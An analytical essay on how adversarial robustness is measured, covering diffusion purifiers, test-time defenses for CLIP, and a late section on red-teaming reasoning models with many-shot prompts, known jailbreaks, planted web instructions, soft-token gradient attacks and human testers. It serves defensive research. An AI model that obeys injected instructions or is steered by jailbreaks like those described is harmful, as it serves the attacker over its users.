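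The true robust accuracy of a system that votes could be higher than 17.19%. Suppose a system labels an image correctly 99% of the time. Even if the attacker does nothing, ten draws have about a 10% chance of including at least one error, and an attack that checks ten draws at each of 100 iterations would almost certainly encounter one. The any-error rule is still appropriate for an attacker who can retry many times.

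The majority result is more useful for judging the margin, because the vote behaves almost like a fixed classifier. It also shows how much a poor gradient can still matter, since BPDA left the vote at 72.27% and a surrogate gradient at 43.75%. More draws make DiffPure more robust, so the 39.45% applies to a vote of ten draws.

DiffHammer is also based on the idea that averaging gradients over all draws can mislead the attacker, since some draws are much easier to fool than others. This was a serious problem for the random pairs of networks that Dbouk and Shanbhag studied, but it seems minor for DiffPure. With accurate gradients, DiffHammer reduced the vote's accuracy to 38.28%, only three fewer correct images than with standard AutoAttack. On a guided purifier it did worse than AutoAttack, leaving accuracy at 25.39% instead of 16.8%.

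### An attack without the pixel bound

Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that changes an image smoothly over neighboring pixels. It learns both a separate blurring filter for each location and direct changes to the image. Instead of capping the change to each pixel value, it limits the whole image to a score of 0.05 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. This is a different threat model, so a successful attack doesn't imply that there is an image within 8/255 of the original that fools the classifier.

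Under this attack, DiffPure with a majority vote over 128 draws kept 2.73% accuracy on WideResNet-28-10 and 3.13% on WideResNet-70-16. Using an adversarially trained base model didn't help, and accuracy was 0.78%. The simplified denoiser suggests that smooth changes survive purification because they resemble the large natural variation in images' broad patterns of light and color, which a denoiser mostly preserves.

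### TARO and its optimization loop

*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, May 2026) purifies an image by optimization instead of running the usual reverse process. In each of 20 iterations, it makes two copies of the current image, adds more noise to one than the other, and denoises both. The noisier copy yields a coarse image, and the other preserves more detail. TARO combines the two results into a target, emphasizing the detail that the coarse image lacks, and moves the current image toward that target. A hybrid version also uses a network trained on examples of adversarial perturbations.

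In the main CIFAR-10 test at 8/255, TARO had 88.27% robust accuracy, while its undefended WideResNet-28-10 had 0.0%. The attack was PGD with 20 steps and 20 draws. It ran the whole defense forward but used a one-step approximation of the gradient through TARO's optimization loop, rather than differentiating through all of it.

The paper reports a smaller test on 128 images that used AutoAttack with EOT and gradients through the full loop. Under this attack, TARO's accuracy was 71.09% and the hybrid's was 87.50%. TARO's result is 17 points below its headline figure of 88.27%, so at least that much of the headline figure was probably search gap, allowing for the small sample. The remaining accuracy is uncertain, because Lee and Kim had found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD with EOT against diffusion purifiers. A convincing test would combine PGD, the full-loop gradient and a few hundred steps.

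Inside its loop, TARO saves computation by treating its target as a constant when it computes each update. If the attacker's software does the same, the attacker's gradient omits the target's dependence on the image. For a plain gradient step, the derivative of the whole loop then reduces to a multiple of the identity, so the supposed full gradient becomes BPDA. Wesego and Rooshenas intend the target to be constant only for the defense's own update. They also tested TARO without the shortcut, and it kept 86.51%, but that test used the main attack with its one-step approximation.

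Two versions of CLIPure, an earlier purifier with an optimization loop, had reported accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0%. Both fell to 0.0% when Wesego and Rooshenas preserved the gradient through the loop. A common software package discards this gradient by default.

TARO's paper also includes the low-frequency attack from DiffBreak. On 64 images, the attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% for both DiffPure and a purifier that denoises only once, while the TARO hybrid kept 90.10%. The hybrid's result is less certain than the two zeros because the paper describes full differentiation through the loop only for the AutoAttack test. Perturbations made against DiffPure and replayed on the hybrid left it with 94.7% accuracy, as replayed attacks are usually weaker.

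### How much of DiffPure's accuracy is margin

The base models in these tests have essentially no robust accuracy at 8/255, so they can't account for any of DiffPure's robust accuracy. With a vote over ten draws, a larger margin can account for at most about 39 points of that accuracy, subject to sampling error, and some of those points may still be search gap.

Attacks probably no longer miss many failing inputs because of the long denoising loop. Li and colleagues tested DiffPure with a sampler that adds no fresh noise during denoising, and its robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 denoising steps and 41.41% with one. The accuracy was nearly the same even though a single step is easy to backpropagate through, with no long chain in which the gradient could vanish.

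Randomness is harder to rule out. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), Liu and colleagues attacked diffusion purifiers using advance knowledge of their random draws. They concluded that these defenses avoid attacks mostly through randomness and remove perturbations poorly, so an attacker who knows the noise can usually find a nearby image that the classifier mislabels.

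This doesn't mean the whole gain is search gap. An image misclassified under one draw of the noise may be labeled correctly under most others, in which case the vote still labels it correctly. To fool the vote, the attacker needs one image that is misclassified under most draws, and the nearest such image may be farther from the original. Randomness can therefore give a vote a larger margin than any of its individual draws has. A system that purifies once benefits less, because an attacker who can resubmit the image needs only one bad draw.

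Certified denoising, which votes over thousands of noisy copies, can prove that a denoiser and an ordinary classifier together have a margin, but only for small changes, typically measured in straight-line distance. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74, while the usual straight-line test allows 0.5. DiffPure does well in that easier test, with 79.45% accuracy under PGD and EOT. At 8/255 it has no comparable proof, and its measured accuracy is well below the roughly 65% that Wesego and Rooshenas list for adversarially trained networks of the same architecture.

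## Defenses for CLIP tested only against attacks on the base model

DiffPure's original evaluation attacked the whole system, though with poor gradients. A newer group of test-time defenses protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and most of their headline scores come from attacks on CLIP alone.

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding and one that does the same for text. Its developers trained the networks on 400 million image-text pairs, so that an image and its caption get embeddings that point in similar directions. To classify an image, the user writes a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption whose embedding is closest in direction to the image's. This works for labels that nobody trained CLIP to recognize, so many other systems build on it.

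CLIP is as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as other ordinarily trained networks. Across 16 datasets, ten steps of PGD lower its average accuracy from 61.5% to 2.7% at a bound of 1/255, and to 0.1% at 4/255. Adversarial training helps, but it takes a lot of compute and makes CLIP much less accurate on clean images. Since 2025, researchers have therefore proposed many defenses that need no training and run only at test time.

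### Attacking the attacked image

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, introduced test-time counterattack (TTC), which runs PGD on the incoming image:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and measure how far the embedding moves, relative to its length.
2. If it moves by 20% or more, classify the noisy image and stop.
3. Otherwise, use a few steps of PGD to push the embedding as far as possible from its starting point, while changing no pixel value by more than 4/255.
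4. Average the perturbations from all the steps, giving each about seven times the weight of the one before. Add the result to the image and classify it.

The second step relies on what Xing and colleagues call false stability. They found that weak noise moves the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean ones, so an unusually stable embedding suggests an attack. The counterattack only moves the embedding away from where the attacker left it. It doesn't need to know the right label, but nothing steers the embedding toward that label.

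Under attack at 1/255, TTC raised average accuracy from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. Under the stronger attack at 4/255, TTC used five PGD steps instead of two. It raised average accuracy from 0.1% to 20.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points.

### Correcting the embedding

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, proposed changing the embedding instead of the image. Their augmentation-based correction also has four steps:

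1. Compute the embeddings of the image and of five altered views: its mirror image, and rotations by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction.
2. Subtract the image's embedding from each view's embedding.
3. Check whether the five differences point the same way, by averaging the cosine of the angle between each difference and their mean. If the result is 0.85 or less, leave the embedding alone.
4. Otherwise, add seven times the mean difference to the image's embedding, and classify the result.

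An adversarial perturbation depends on the exact arrangement of the pixels, so flipping or rotating the image undoes part of its effect. The embeddings of an attacked image's views should therefore shift in a similar direction, back toward the clean image's embedding, while those of a clean image's views scatter. Multiplying the mean difference between the views' embeddings and the original image's embedding by seven moves the image's embedding far past those of the views.

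ATAC takes 18 seconds to process 1,000 images, compared with about 4 seconds for CLIP alone. Under PGD attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/255, ATAC's accuracy averaged 80.9% over 13 datasets, while TTC's averaged 19.7%.

### R-TPT and the defenses of 2026

Robust test-time prompt tuning (R-TPT, 2025) makes 64 altered views of each image and adjusts the text prompts to make CLIP's predictions more confident. It then combines the predictions, giving less weight to views that look unreliable. R-TPT takes about 250 times as long as CLIP alone. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that nearly all of its benefit comes from combining the views. The weighted combination had 61.6% accuracy under attack without prompt tuning and 61.9% with it.

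They propose a better test for suspicious images. Strong noise reverses false stability by moving the embeddings of attacked images more than those of clean ones. Their "drift gate" therefore adds strong noise to each image and applies a defense such as TTC only if the embedding moves far enough.

Other 2026 methods vary the strength of the correction or look for signs of an attack inside the network. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) proposes MAC, which runs a counterattack on two views and scales each one by how unstable the view appears. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies of the image and moves the original embedding past that average, adding more noise to the copies when the image seems more heavily attacked. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) edits one layer of CLIP so that attacked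 images trigger a recognizable internal signal, then counterattacks only the images that trigger it.

### An attacker who doesn't know about the defense

The standard test of these defenses is a base-only attack, which replays adversarial images made against CLIP alone. Xing and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker who knows CLIP's parameters and can compute its gradients, but has no access to "the test-time operations made by the end user". The drift-gating paper assumes attackers who "rely on publicly available pretrained models and are unaware of the deployed defense", and notes that TTC and R-TPT used the same protocol.

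There is a reasonable case for testing only against attacks on the base model, because anyone can download CLIP, while the code a company wraps around it may never leave the company's servers. An attacker who wants to fool many services at once might well compute perturbations on the public model and hope they work on all of them. A defense that stops most of these attacks is useful, even if a better-informed attacker could get past it.

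Attacking only CLIP measures resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. It gives little information about the robust margin of the composed classifier, CLIP plus the defense, whose nearest failing inputs can differ from CLIP's. The defense may not stay secret either, since several of these papers publish their code, and an attacker who suspects a defense can try the published ones in turn.

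Malik and colleagues add that the assumption suits their gate because the gate uses noise only to detect attacks, and the defense itself works on the original image. But the gate decides whether the defense runs, so it is part of the function from image to label, and an attacker can try to keep the embedding's movement below the threshold.

Base-only scores are also hard to compare. In the tables of Xing and colleagues, adversarially trained versions of CLIP are attacked end to end, using their own weights, while TTC is tested on images made to attack a different system. Scores for the same defense can also vary widely between tests. Under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, TTC had 6.8% accuracy in Kim and Um's tests and 69.7% in the drift-gating tests, on largely the same datasets. The drift-gating tests used a larger version of CLIP, which probably explains some of the 63-point gap, but scores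 that vary this much are a poor basis for ranking defenses.

### More accurate under attack than without one

ATAC is more accurate under attack than on clean images on all 13 of the paper's datasets. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy is 86.27% under attack and 52.65% on clean images. On Country211, where the model guesses which country a photograph is from, its accuracy is 65.55% under attack and 16.45% on clean images.

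True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the unchanged image is always inside the ε-ball. Leaving every image unchanged would cause more errors than this attack does. Even without a stronger attack, this shows that at least 33 points of the CIFAR-100 score and 49 points of the Country211 score are search gap.

Su and Balogh noticed the anomaly and explain it convincingly. An untargeted attack raises the loss of the true label, so it moves the embedding away from that label. The direction of the movement therefore contains information about the true label, and the defense can recover the label by moving the embedding back.

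For example, let an image's score be positive when the system labels it correctly and negative otherwise. Suppose CLIP gets a clean image slightly wrong, with a score of −0.1. PGD, which uses the true label, still attacks the image and pushes the score down to −1.1. Flipping and rotating the image undoes half of the push, so the views score −0.6. ATAC takes the difference of 0.5, multiplies it by seven and adds it to −1.1, which gives +2.4. The system now labels the image correctly, although CLIP got it wrong before the attack.

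As printed, the formulas in the ATAC paper would move the embedding away from the views. They subtract each view's embedding from the image's and then *add* seven times the average difference, which in the example gives −1.1 − 3.5 = −4.6. The paper's explanation and results only make sense if the correction goes toward the views, so the sign is probably a notation error.

If the attack lowers the score by s and the views undo half of that, the corrected score is −0.1 − s + 3.5s, or −0.1 + 2.5s, which rises with the strength of the attack. Su and Balogh tested this by raising the bound from 4/255 to 127.5/255, and ATAC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 91.80% to 98.25%. A bound of 127.5/255 is half the range of a pixel value, enough to turn every image into the same uniform gray. Any classifier gives that gray image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy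 is at most about 10%, and at least 88 points of the 98.25% are search gap.

They also tried attacks that leak less, again computed on CLIP alone at 4/255. The table shows averages over six datasets, on which ATAC's mean clean accuracy is 58.1%.

| Attack | Accuracy with ATAC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, using the true label | 81.4% |
| The same, stopped at CLIP's first wrong answer | 54.1% |
| Push the embedding away from the original, using no label | 37.5% |
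| Push toward a chosen wrong label | 35.4% |

The targeted attack may do so much better because reversing a push toward a wrong label leads away from that label but not necessarily toward the right one. The anomaly mostly disappears in these tests, though Su and Balogh write that it disappears completely. On DTD, a dataset of textures, ATAC is still more accurate under the attack that stops early (49.7%) than on clean images (38.5%).

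They also argue that ATAC's scores under the weaker-leaking attacks are mostly better than its rivals' scores. But the rivals' scores come from ordinary PGD, so the comparison doesn't show how those defenses would do under a targeted attack.

An evaluator can remove part of the leak by attacking only the images that CLIP classifies correctly. ReACT-CLIP's evaluation does this, and its appendix criticizes the evaluations of two related defenses, AOM and Defend-CLIP, for crediting the defenses with images that CLIP had misclassified from the start. This method leaves some images unattacked, as the replay error of 2022 did, but here CLIP already misclassifies those images.

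It also doesn't remove the anomaly. AOM moves every embedding toward the average of several noisy copies and past it. In the same evaluation on nine datasets, AOM had 61.1% accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255 but 51.9% on clean images. Its correction probably causes errors on many clean images that CLIP had labeled correctly, while an attack on the same images gives the correction a useful direction.

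ReACT-CLIP shows a milder version of the problem. Its average accuracy over 12 datasets is 58.5% at an attack bound of 1/255, 61.0% at 4/255, 59.9% at 8/255 and 59.8% at 16/255. Malik and colleagues present this nearly constant accuracy as the defense's main strength. But an attacker with a larger bound can still use every image allowed under a smaller one, so true robust accuracy never rises with the bound. Leaving aside the defense's random noise, it is at most 58.5% at all four bounds. Malik and colleagues explain that weakly attacked images are harder to tell from clean ones, so the defense sometimes fails to correct them. An attacker who knew this would use only a small part of a large bound.

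Accuracy that rises under attack is strong evidence of a weak attack, but its absence proves little, because a better gate can hide the anomaly. The drift-gating paper measured TTC with three different gates, again under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255:

| When TTC counterattacks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 21.3% | 70.9% |
| When weak noise moves the embedding too little | 61.7% | 69.7% |
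| When strong noise moves the embedding a lot | 73.2% | 69.6% |

The numbers in the last row look normal because accuracy is lower under attack than without it. But every row uses the same counterattack, and the drift gate has only stopped it from damaging clean images. The first row suggests a way to attack the system. If an attacker could slightly change a clean image to trigger the gate, without pushing the embedding away from its true label, the counterattack might cause most of the damage.

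### Attacks that include the defense

Some of these papers do report attacks designed with knowledge of the defense. The first two rows of the table are averages over the same six datasets, calculated from the individual results because the averages printed in the ATAC paper are slightly wrong.

| Defense | Test | Clean | Attack on CLIP alone | Attack that uses the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
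| TTC | Six datasets, 4/255 | 54.7% | 16.5% | 1.1% |
| ATAC | Six datasets, 4/255 | 57.3% | 79.7% | 7.7% |
| MAC | Ten datasets, 4/255 | 58.7% | 45.2% | 17.5% |
| Backdoor as Probe | ImageNet, 1/255 | 60.3% | 39.6% | 27.2% |

Xing and colleagues acknowledged that adaptive attacks can get around test-time defenses. They described an attack on TTC that replaces the counterattack with a single step so that the attacker can differentiate through it, but they reported no results. The 1.1% comes from Su and Balogh, who ran that attack to compare TTC with ATAC. They also added a second attack on TTC, which was slightly weaker and left 2.4%. They list a smaller counterattack limit for this test than for their main one (2/255 instead of 4/255), which may have made TTC somewhat easier to break.

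They tried two strategies against ATAC. "Avoid" raises CLIP's loss while keeping the views' differences scattered, so that the correction stays off. It reduced accuracy to 24.6%. Its two aims conflict, because raising the loss of the true label makes the differences line up. "Lure" turns the correction on and raises the loss of the corrected prediction, which reduced accuracy to 7.7%.

Su and Balogh suspect that Lure finds perturbations that flips and rotations don't undo. In the earlier example, if an image has a clean score of +0.3 and a push of 0.5 remains in every view, the image and its views all score −0.2. The correction then has nothing to reverse, and the answer stays wrong. The smaller push here does more damage than the larger one from ordinary PGD.

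They describe the remaining accuracy as nontrivial, and ATAC does keep more of it than TTC. But Lure ran for only ten steps, and ATAC's flips and rotations are fixed and differentiable, so nothing obvious prevents a much longer attack with several restarts. They also cite as an advantage that attacking ATAC takes more than four times as long as attacking TTC, but that is still only about 0.65 seconds per image.

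On the same six datasets, a version of CLIP adversarially trained on small images has 7.6% accuracy under ordinary PGD, almost the same as ATAC under Lure. ATAC appears to have a 72-point advantage in robust accuracy when the attack targets only the base model, but this advantage disappears under Lure. ATAC's clean accuracy is still far higher (57.3% against 34.1%), which may be a good reason to prefer it.

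When Kim and Um used BPDA to attack MAC's entire pipeline, accuracy fell from 45.2% to 17.5%. Their table also lists R-TPT at 36.2% and TTC at 2.4% in this test. Those two figures only measure how well images made to attack MAC transfer to other defenses, so R-TPT's higher score doesn't mean it is more robust.

The attack on Backdoor as Probe covers only part of the defense. It raises the loss of the edited CLIP model and suppresses the internal signal that reveals an attack, but it leaves out the counterattack that the signal triggers. The attack left 27.2% accuracy with a weight of 0.1 on suppressing the signal and 34.7% with a weight of 1, because the larger weight made it raise the loss too little. Wang and colleagues tried only four weights, with ten PGD steps each. An attack that also differentiates through the counterattack could use images that still trigger the signal, and it might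 lower accuracy below 27.2%.

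## Reasoning as a step inside the attacked function

Because a reasoning model samples each token at random, the same prompt can lead to different chains of reasoning before the answer. Call the prompt x, the chain c and the answer y. The probability of an answer is a sum over every chain the model could have written:

P(y|x) = Σ_c P(c|x) · P(y|x, c).

Here P(c|x) is the probability that the model writes chain c after reading the prompt x, and P(y|x, c) is the probability that it then answers y. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer y* needs a prompt that makes P(y*|x), the sum over all chains, large, whatever the chains look like.

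Suppose 90% of a model's chains apply the relevant rule correctly, and 1% of those still end in y*. The other 10% overlook the rule, and half of them end in y*. The attack then succeeds 5.9% of the time. If the attacker raises the share of chains that overlook the rule to 40%, the attack succeeds 20.6% of the time. The attacker can also keep the original 90/10 split and make the model output y* more often after a chain that applies the rule correctly. If 30% of those chains end in y*, the attack succeeds 32% of the time.

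### Chains and purified images

A reasoning chain resembles the output of a randomized purifier such as DiffPure. Both depend on the input and on chance, and both come between the input and the final answer. Reasoning chains also raise the same scoring problems. An attacker who can retry needs only one bad chain, unless the system samples several and takes a vote.

Unlike a reasoning chain, a purifier replaces the input. DiffPure's base model receives only the cleaned image, whereas a reasoning model conditions its answer on the whole prompt as well as the chain, which is why x appears in P(y|x, c). The attacker's text can therefore affect the answer even when the chain is flawless.

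Text is also discrete, which makes gradients harder to get. The noise in a diffusion purifier doesn't depend on the image, so an attacker can hold it fixed and differentiate through the rest. In a reasoning model, changing the prompt changes which chains the model is likely to write. If x stands for the lists of numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, the exact gradient of the attacker's goal is an average over sampled chains:

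∇P(y*|x) = average of [P(y*|x, c) · ∇log P(c|x) + ∇P(y*|x, c)].

The first term favors chains that lead to the target, and the second makes the target more likely after the chains the model already writes. Both shrink in proportion to P(y*|x, c). If the target is very unlikely after every sampled chain, the attacker has almost no gradient to follow, much like PGD on a classifier with vanishing gradients.

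Text has no natural ε-ball, because two prompts can differ by one word and mean opposite things, or share no words and ask for the same thing.

The difference from a diffusion purifier that most favors the defender is that a reasoning chain can apply a stated rule. A purifier suppresses changes that natural images rarely show, whoever made them. A reasoning model can follow an instruction such as "ignore the text between these tags", which depends on where the text is and not on what it looks like. If every chain followed that rule and every answer followed its chain, nothing inside the tags could change the answer. The projection in the two-dimensional example was a similar defense, which set v to 0 and more than tripled the margin. But the projection sets v to 0 for every input, while a language model has to read the tagged text with the rest of the input, and that text can affect whether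 the model follows the rule.

### Optimizing a single chain

Because the exact gradient is so hard to estimate, an attacker may pick one chain and work on that. No term in the sum is negative, so for any chain c,

P(y*|x) ≥ P(c|x) · P(y*|x, c).

The right-hand side is the probability that the model writes exactly this chain and then gives the target answer. The attacker can compute it in one pass through the model and differentiate it without sampling. It is a lower bound on the total probability of the target answer, so raising it raises the attacker's guaranteed minimum chance of success.

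The bound is usually very loose. If a chain has 500 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole chain has a probability of about 10⁻²³, even if the target answer is certain to follow. The bound may also rank prompts in the wrong order, which does more harm than looseness alone. Suppose prompt A produces the chosen chain and the target answer together 10% of the time, and every other chain still ends in the correct answer. Prompt B produces that combination only 0.1% of the time, but thousands of other chains also end in the target, for a total of 80%. An attacker who optimizes the single chain will choose A and measure a 10% success rate.

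Longer chains probably make this worse. With a 2,000-token chain and a five-token answer, the attacker has to find a change that keeps the chain probable while altering the answer. A prompt that worked by changing the reasoning would score badly on this objective. This kind of attack could therefore weaken as the model reasons for longer, even if the strongest possible attack did not.

### The tests on o1-preview and o1-mini

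Zaremba and colleagues used this single-chain objective for their gradient attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, and also ran several attacks that need no gradients. They varied how much compute the models spent on reasoning, without telling the models what kind of attack was being used. More reasoning also tends to improve the models' ordinary performance, whereas most of the image defenses reduced clean accuracy.

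Most of their tasks have an answer that anyone can check. In the math tasks, the prompt contains an addition, a multiplication or a problem from MATH, a standard collection of harder problems. It also contains a tagged span of text that the attacker controls and the model must ignore. The attacker tries to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Another task tests unambiguous rules from OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave, and a third uses the web page with planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED".

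Other tasks draw on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests for harmful help and known techniques for getting models to comply. For these requests, it is often unclear which answers break the rules.

The attacks differ in how much they were adapted to the system under test:

| Attack | Attacker's resource | Searched against the reasoning model? | Gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot prompt, full of examples that show the wrong behavior | Length of the prompt | No, the same attack for every model | No |
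| Known jailbreaks from StrongREJECT | Fixed set of 35 | No | No |
| Instructions planted in web pages | Number of insertions | No | No |
| A program in which another language model writes attacks and learns from failures | Up to 25 tries | Yes | No |
| Human testers | Attempts until a success | Yes | No |
| Optimized embedding vectors, with no norm cap | Number of vectors, training steps | Partly, through chains sampled beforehand | Yes |
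| Optimized embedding vectors, with a norm cap | Number of vectors, training steps | Partly, through chains sampled beforehand | Yes |

They also tested adversarial images made for other systems, where longer reasoning generally helped.

### Where success fell toward zero

On the math tasks, many-shot attacks succeeded more often with longer prompts, but at any fixed prompt length, the success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. One published chain of thought shows how the defense can work against an attacker who filled the tagged span with multiplication problems that all had the answer 42. The model wrote that it might make sense to continue the pattern, then noted that the examples were inside the tags. It multiplied 66 by 53 and answered 3,498.

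Attack success sometimes rose before it fell as the model reasoned more, most clearly when the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer. Zaremba and colleagues think this happens because the model must be able to solve the problem before it can give the answer the attacker wants. A model that barely reasons may resist such an attack only because it can't work out that answer.

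The attack program produced a similar decline on the math tasks, though part of it may come from how the results are plotted. The horizontal axis shows the model's compute over one attack run, and a run ends at the first success or after 25 tries. If that compute is summed over all tries in a run, runs that succeed early will show little compute and runs that fail all 25 tries will show a lot. The graph would then show a decline even if reasoning had no effect.

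In most settings, planted web instructions never succeeded once the model reasoned long enough. When the model received a series of web results, increasing the number of insertions from one to 256 didn't raise the success rate much. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that messages between the last web result and the answer may have weakened the attack, and leave stronger planted instructions to future work.

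### What the gradient attacks found

A language model turns each token into an embedding vector before processing it. In a soft-token attack, the attacker writes arbitrary vectors directly into the tagged span instead of choosing tokens, so gradient descent can adjust them smoothly. Ordinary users of commercial models don't have this access, but the attack is the closest equivalent in these experiments to PGD on an image.

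Zaremba and colleagues sampled chains from the model for a set of training problems. They then optimized the vectors to maximize the probability of each sampled chain followed by the attacker's answer. They put the same vectors into new problems and let the model reason freely.

Without a norm cap, the vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the length of those of real tokens, and adding more of them quickly brought the success rate close to one. In the capped version, the attacker shrank the vectors back to the average length of a real token's vector every few steps, much as PGD projects an image back into the ε-ball. With the cap, longer reasoning made the attack less successful on a multiplication task, but an attack with enough vectors still worked quite well at every amount of compute tested. Longer reasoning helped the defense in nearly all the soft-token tests, though it helped least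 when the user's problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

A reasoning step that leaves the original input in place can still be attacked, as an attack with a single uncapped vector shows. The user asked for the smallest positive integer b for which x² + bx + 2008 factors. The model found the right value, 259, and wrote that it should ignore the tagged text, but then answered 42. The chain was still careful, so the attack worked entirely through P(y*|x, c), the probability of the wrong answer given the input and the chain. The attacker's objective rewarded this because it paired sampled chains with a wrong answer.

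Capped vectors left more traces. In one example, the model misread the tagged span in several ways, then went back to the question and correctly answered 6,192.

These results may understate the worst case for several reasons. The objective follows chains the attacker sampled in advance, so it doesn't account for prompts that make the model reason differently. The vectors must also work on problems the attacker didn't train on, while an attacker who optimized for one problem would have more freedom. Zaremba and colleagues say they are less confident that the capped attack is as strong as it could be, because the cap makes optimization harder.

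They also suggest that soft tokens might give an upper bound on an attacker's success, since an arbitrary vector can do whatever a real token can. That would be true of the *best* soft tokens, compared with real prompts of the same length. But the success of the soft tokens that gradient descent found is only a lower bound on what the best ones could achieve, and a bound for one or two vectors wouldn't apply to a prompt of several thousand tokens.

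### Requests with unclear rules

Results on the harmful requests were mixed. The evaluators applied all 35 known jailbreaks to each of 60 requests and scored the worst 10% of the answers. This imitates an attacker who knows which jailbreaks work best on each request. By this measure, robustness rose almost steadily with compute.

The attack program, however, succeeded within a few tries at every level of compute. It could rewrite a request in any way that might still draw out relevant information, and it usually removed the stated harmful purpose in one of its first attempts. This often left a general question that the model's rules allowed it to answer. The benchmark's grader then compared the answer with the *original* request and counted the attack as a success.

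Many-shot prompts raised the same difficulty. They worked less than 5% of the time on the original requests, but up to 25% of the time when the evaluators rephrased them in the past tense. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help. One answer that the grader marked as a failure described how people had plagiarized academic work and contained nothing illegal.

Zaremba and colleagues therefore blame a mismatch between the grader and the model's rules for much of the program's success. Whether or not they are right, more reasoning can't settle a case that the rules leave open. If they are right, some of these "successes" aren't failures of the model, and the measured rate can be higher than the true one. The attack on the multi-resolution ensemble had a similar problem when it exceeded its pixel bound.

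They list four conditions that a model needs in order to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate the parts of its context, such as data from instructions, and higher-ranking instructions from lower-ranking ones.
2. Someone has written rules that say what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows those rules.
4. It can apply them to a particular case, including cases unlike anything in its training.

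Reasoning for longer helps with the fourth condition, but they don't claim that it fully solves even that one. They compare the model to a judge and the rules to the law. Their experiments give the model more time to reason about cases where the rules are clear, but don't address how to write good rules. The test with instructions planted in web pages also depends on the first condition, because a model can't apply the rule if it can't tell a web page from its user's request.

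### Forty people and five levels of reasoning

Human testing gives different evidence from fixed prompts because people can adapt their attacks. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning compute, looking for violations of policies on erotic content, illicit behavior, extremism and self-harm. The levels came in random order, and testers didn't know which one they were attacking. The organizers rotated testers to expose each level to a variety of tactics.

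The testers kept going until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The organizers then tried each level on the 80 prompts that had succeeded against the other four.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of the other levels' prompts that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

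The average number of attempts roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest, but the averages are rough because each level had only 20 successes. If every attempt at a level had the same chance of success, the standard error would be about 2.4 attempts at level 1 and 4.9 at level 5, so the gap of 11.6 attempts between them would be about two standard errors. Levels 2, 3 and 4 are indistinguishable.

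The second row probably exaggerates the effect, because each level was tested on a different set of prompts. Level 1 was tested on prompts that had beaten levels 2 to 5, and level 5 on prompts that had beaten levels 1 to 4. If prompts that beat longer reasoning tend to be stronger in general, level 1's test was harder. The results for the three highest levels are also nearly equal. As with a perturbation replayed on another model, a prompt's failure at a new level doesn't show that a new search would fail there too.

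In new searches, the testers found their 20 failing prompts at all five levels, but extra reasoning slowed the searches.

### Distance measured in attacker effort

In the image tests, the ε-ball determines which inputs count, whatever attack the evaluator runs. Zaremba and colleagues instead plot the attacker's success against the attacker's resources and the model's compute. The closest equivalent to a robust margin in such a plot is the amount of resources the attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate, such as 10%. If that amount grows as the model reasons for longer, the margin may seem to have grown.

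This makes sense for resources that describe the input. A maximum prompt length defines a set of allowed prompts, and a larger maximum allows every prompt that a smaller one does. The same is true of a maximum number of soft tokens, if the attacker may leave some of them without effect. The margin would be the length of the shortest prompt that succeeds 10% of the time, but a test that uses one template gives only an upper bound on that length. For example, if a many-shot prompt needs 1,000 tokens against short chains and 10,000 against long ones, that template has become much less effective, but a different 1,000-token prompt may still work against the long chains.

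The number of attempts or optimization steps measures search effort. Human testers needed about twice as many attempts per success (22.6, up from 11.0), but the prompts they found at level 5 may have been no longer or stranger than those at level 1. The increase could come from a larger margin or from failing inputs that are rarer but just as close, and which one it is can't be determined from the number of attempts.

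Some of the gain on clear-cut tasks is probably real. Many-shot prompts, planted instructions and human testers use no gradients, so vanishing gradients can't explain why these attacks fail more often. In the published chain of thought, the model also recognizes that a rule excludes the attacker's text, which is a plausible way for it to become less sensitive to that text. If reasoning makes the model apply the rule more reliably to every prompt, the nearest prompt that makes the model fail should be farther away or no longer exist.

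It is harder to say how much of the gain is real. The fixed attacks weren't redesigned for a model that reasons at length, so some of the decline could come from their failure to find inputs that would work. The soft-token attack uses gradients, but its objective probably becomes less effective as reasoning chains grow, which would produce the same decline. Even if none of 300 runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be around 1%, which is enough to matter to an attacker with unlimited retries.

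Zaremba and colleagues claim that more reasoning improved robustness across many tasks and attacks. They know that o1-preview and o1-mini can both be broken, and they acknowledge that more effective attacks than theirs may exist. They leave open whether attack success would tend to zero in every setting, and they note that an attacker can sometimes make a model reason too little or waste its reasoning. Results on other language-model defenses support this caution. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for the majority.

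### Newer models with reasoning on and off

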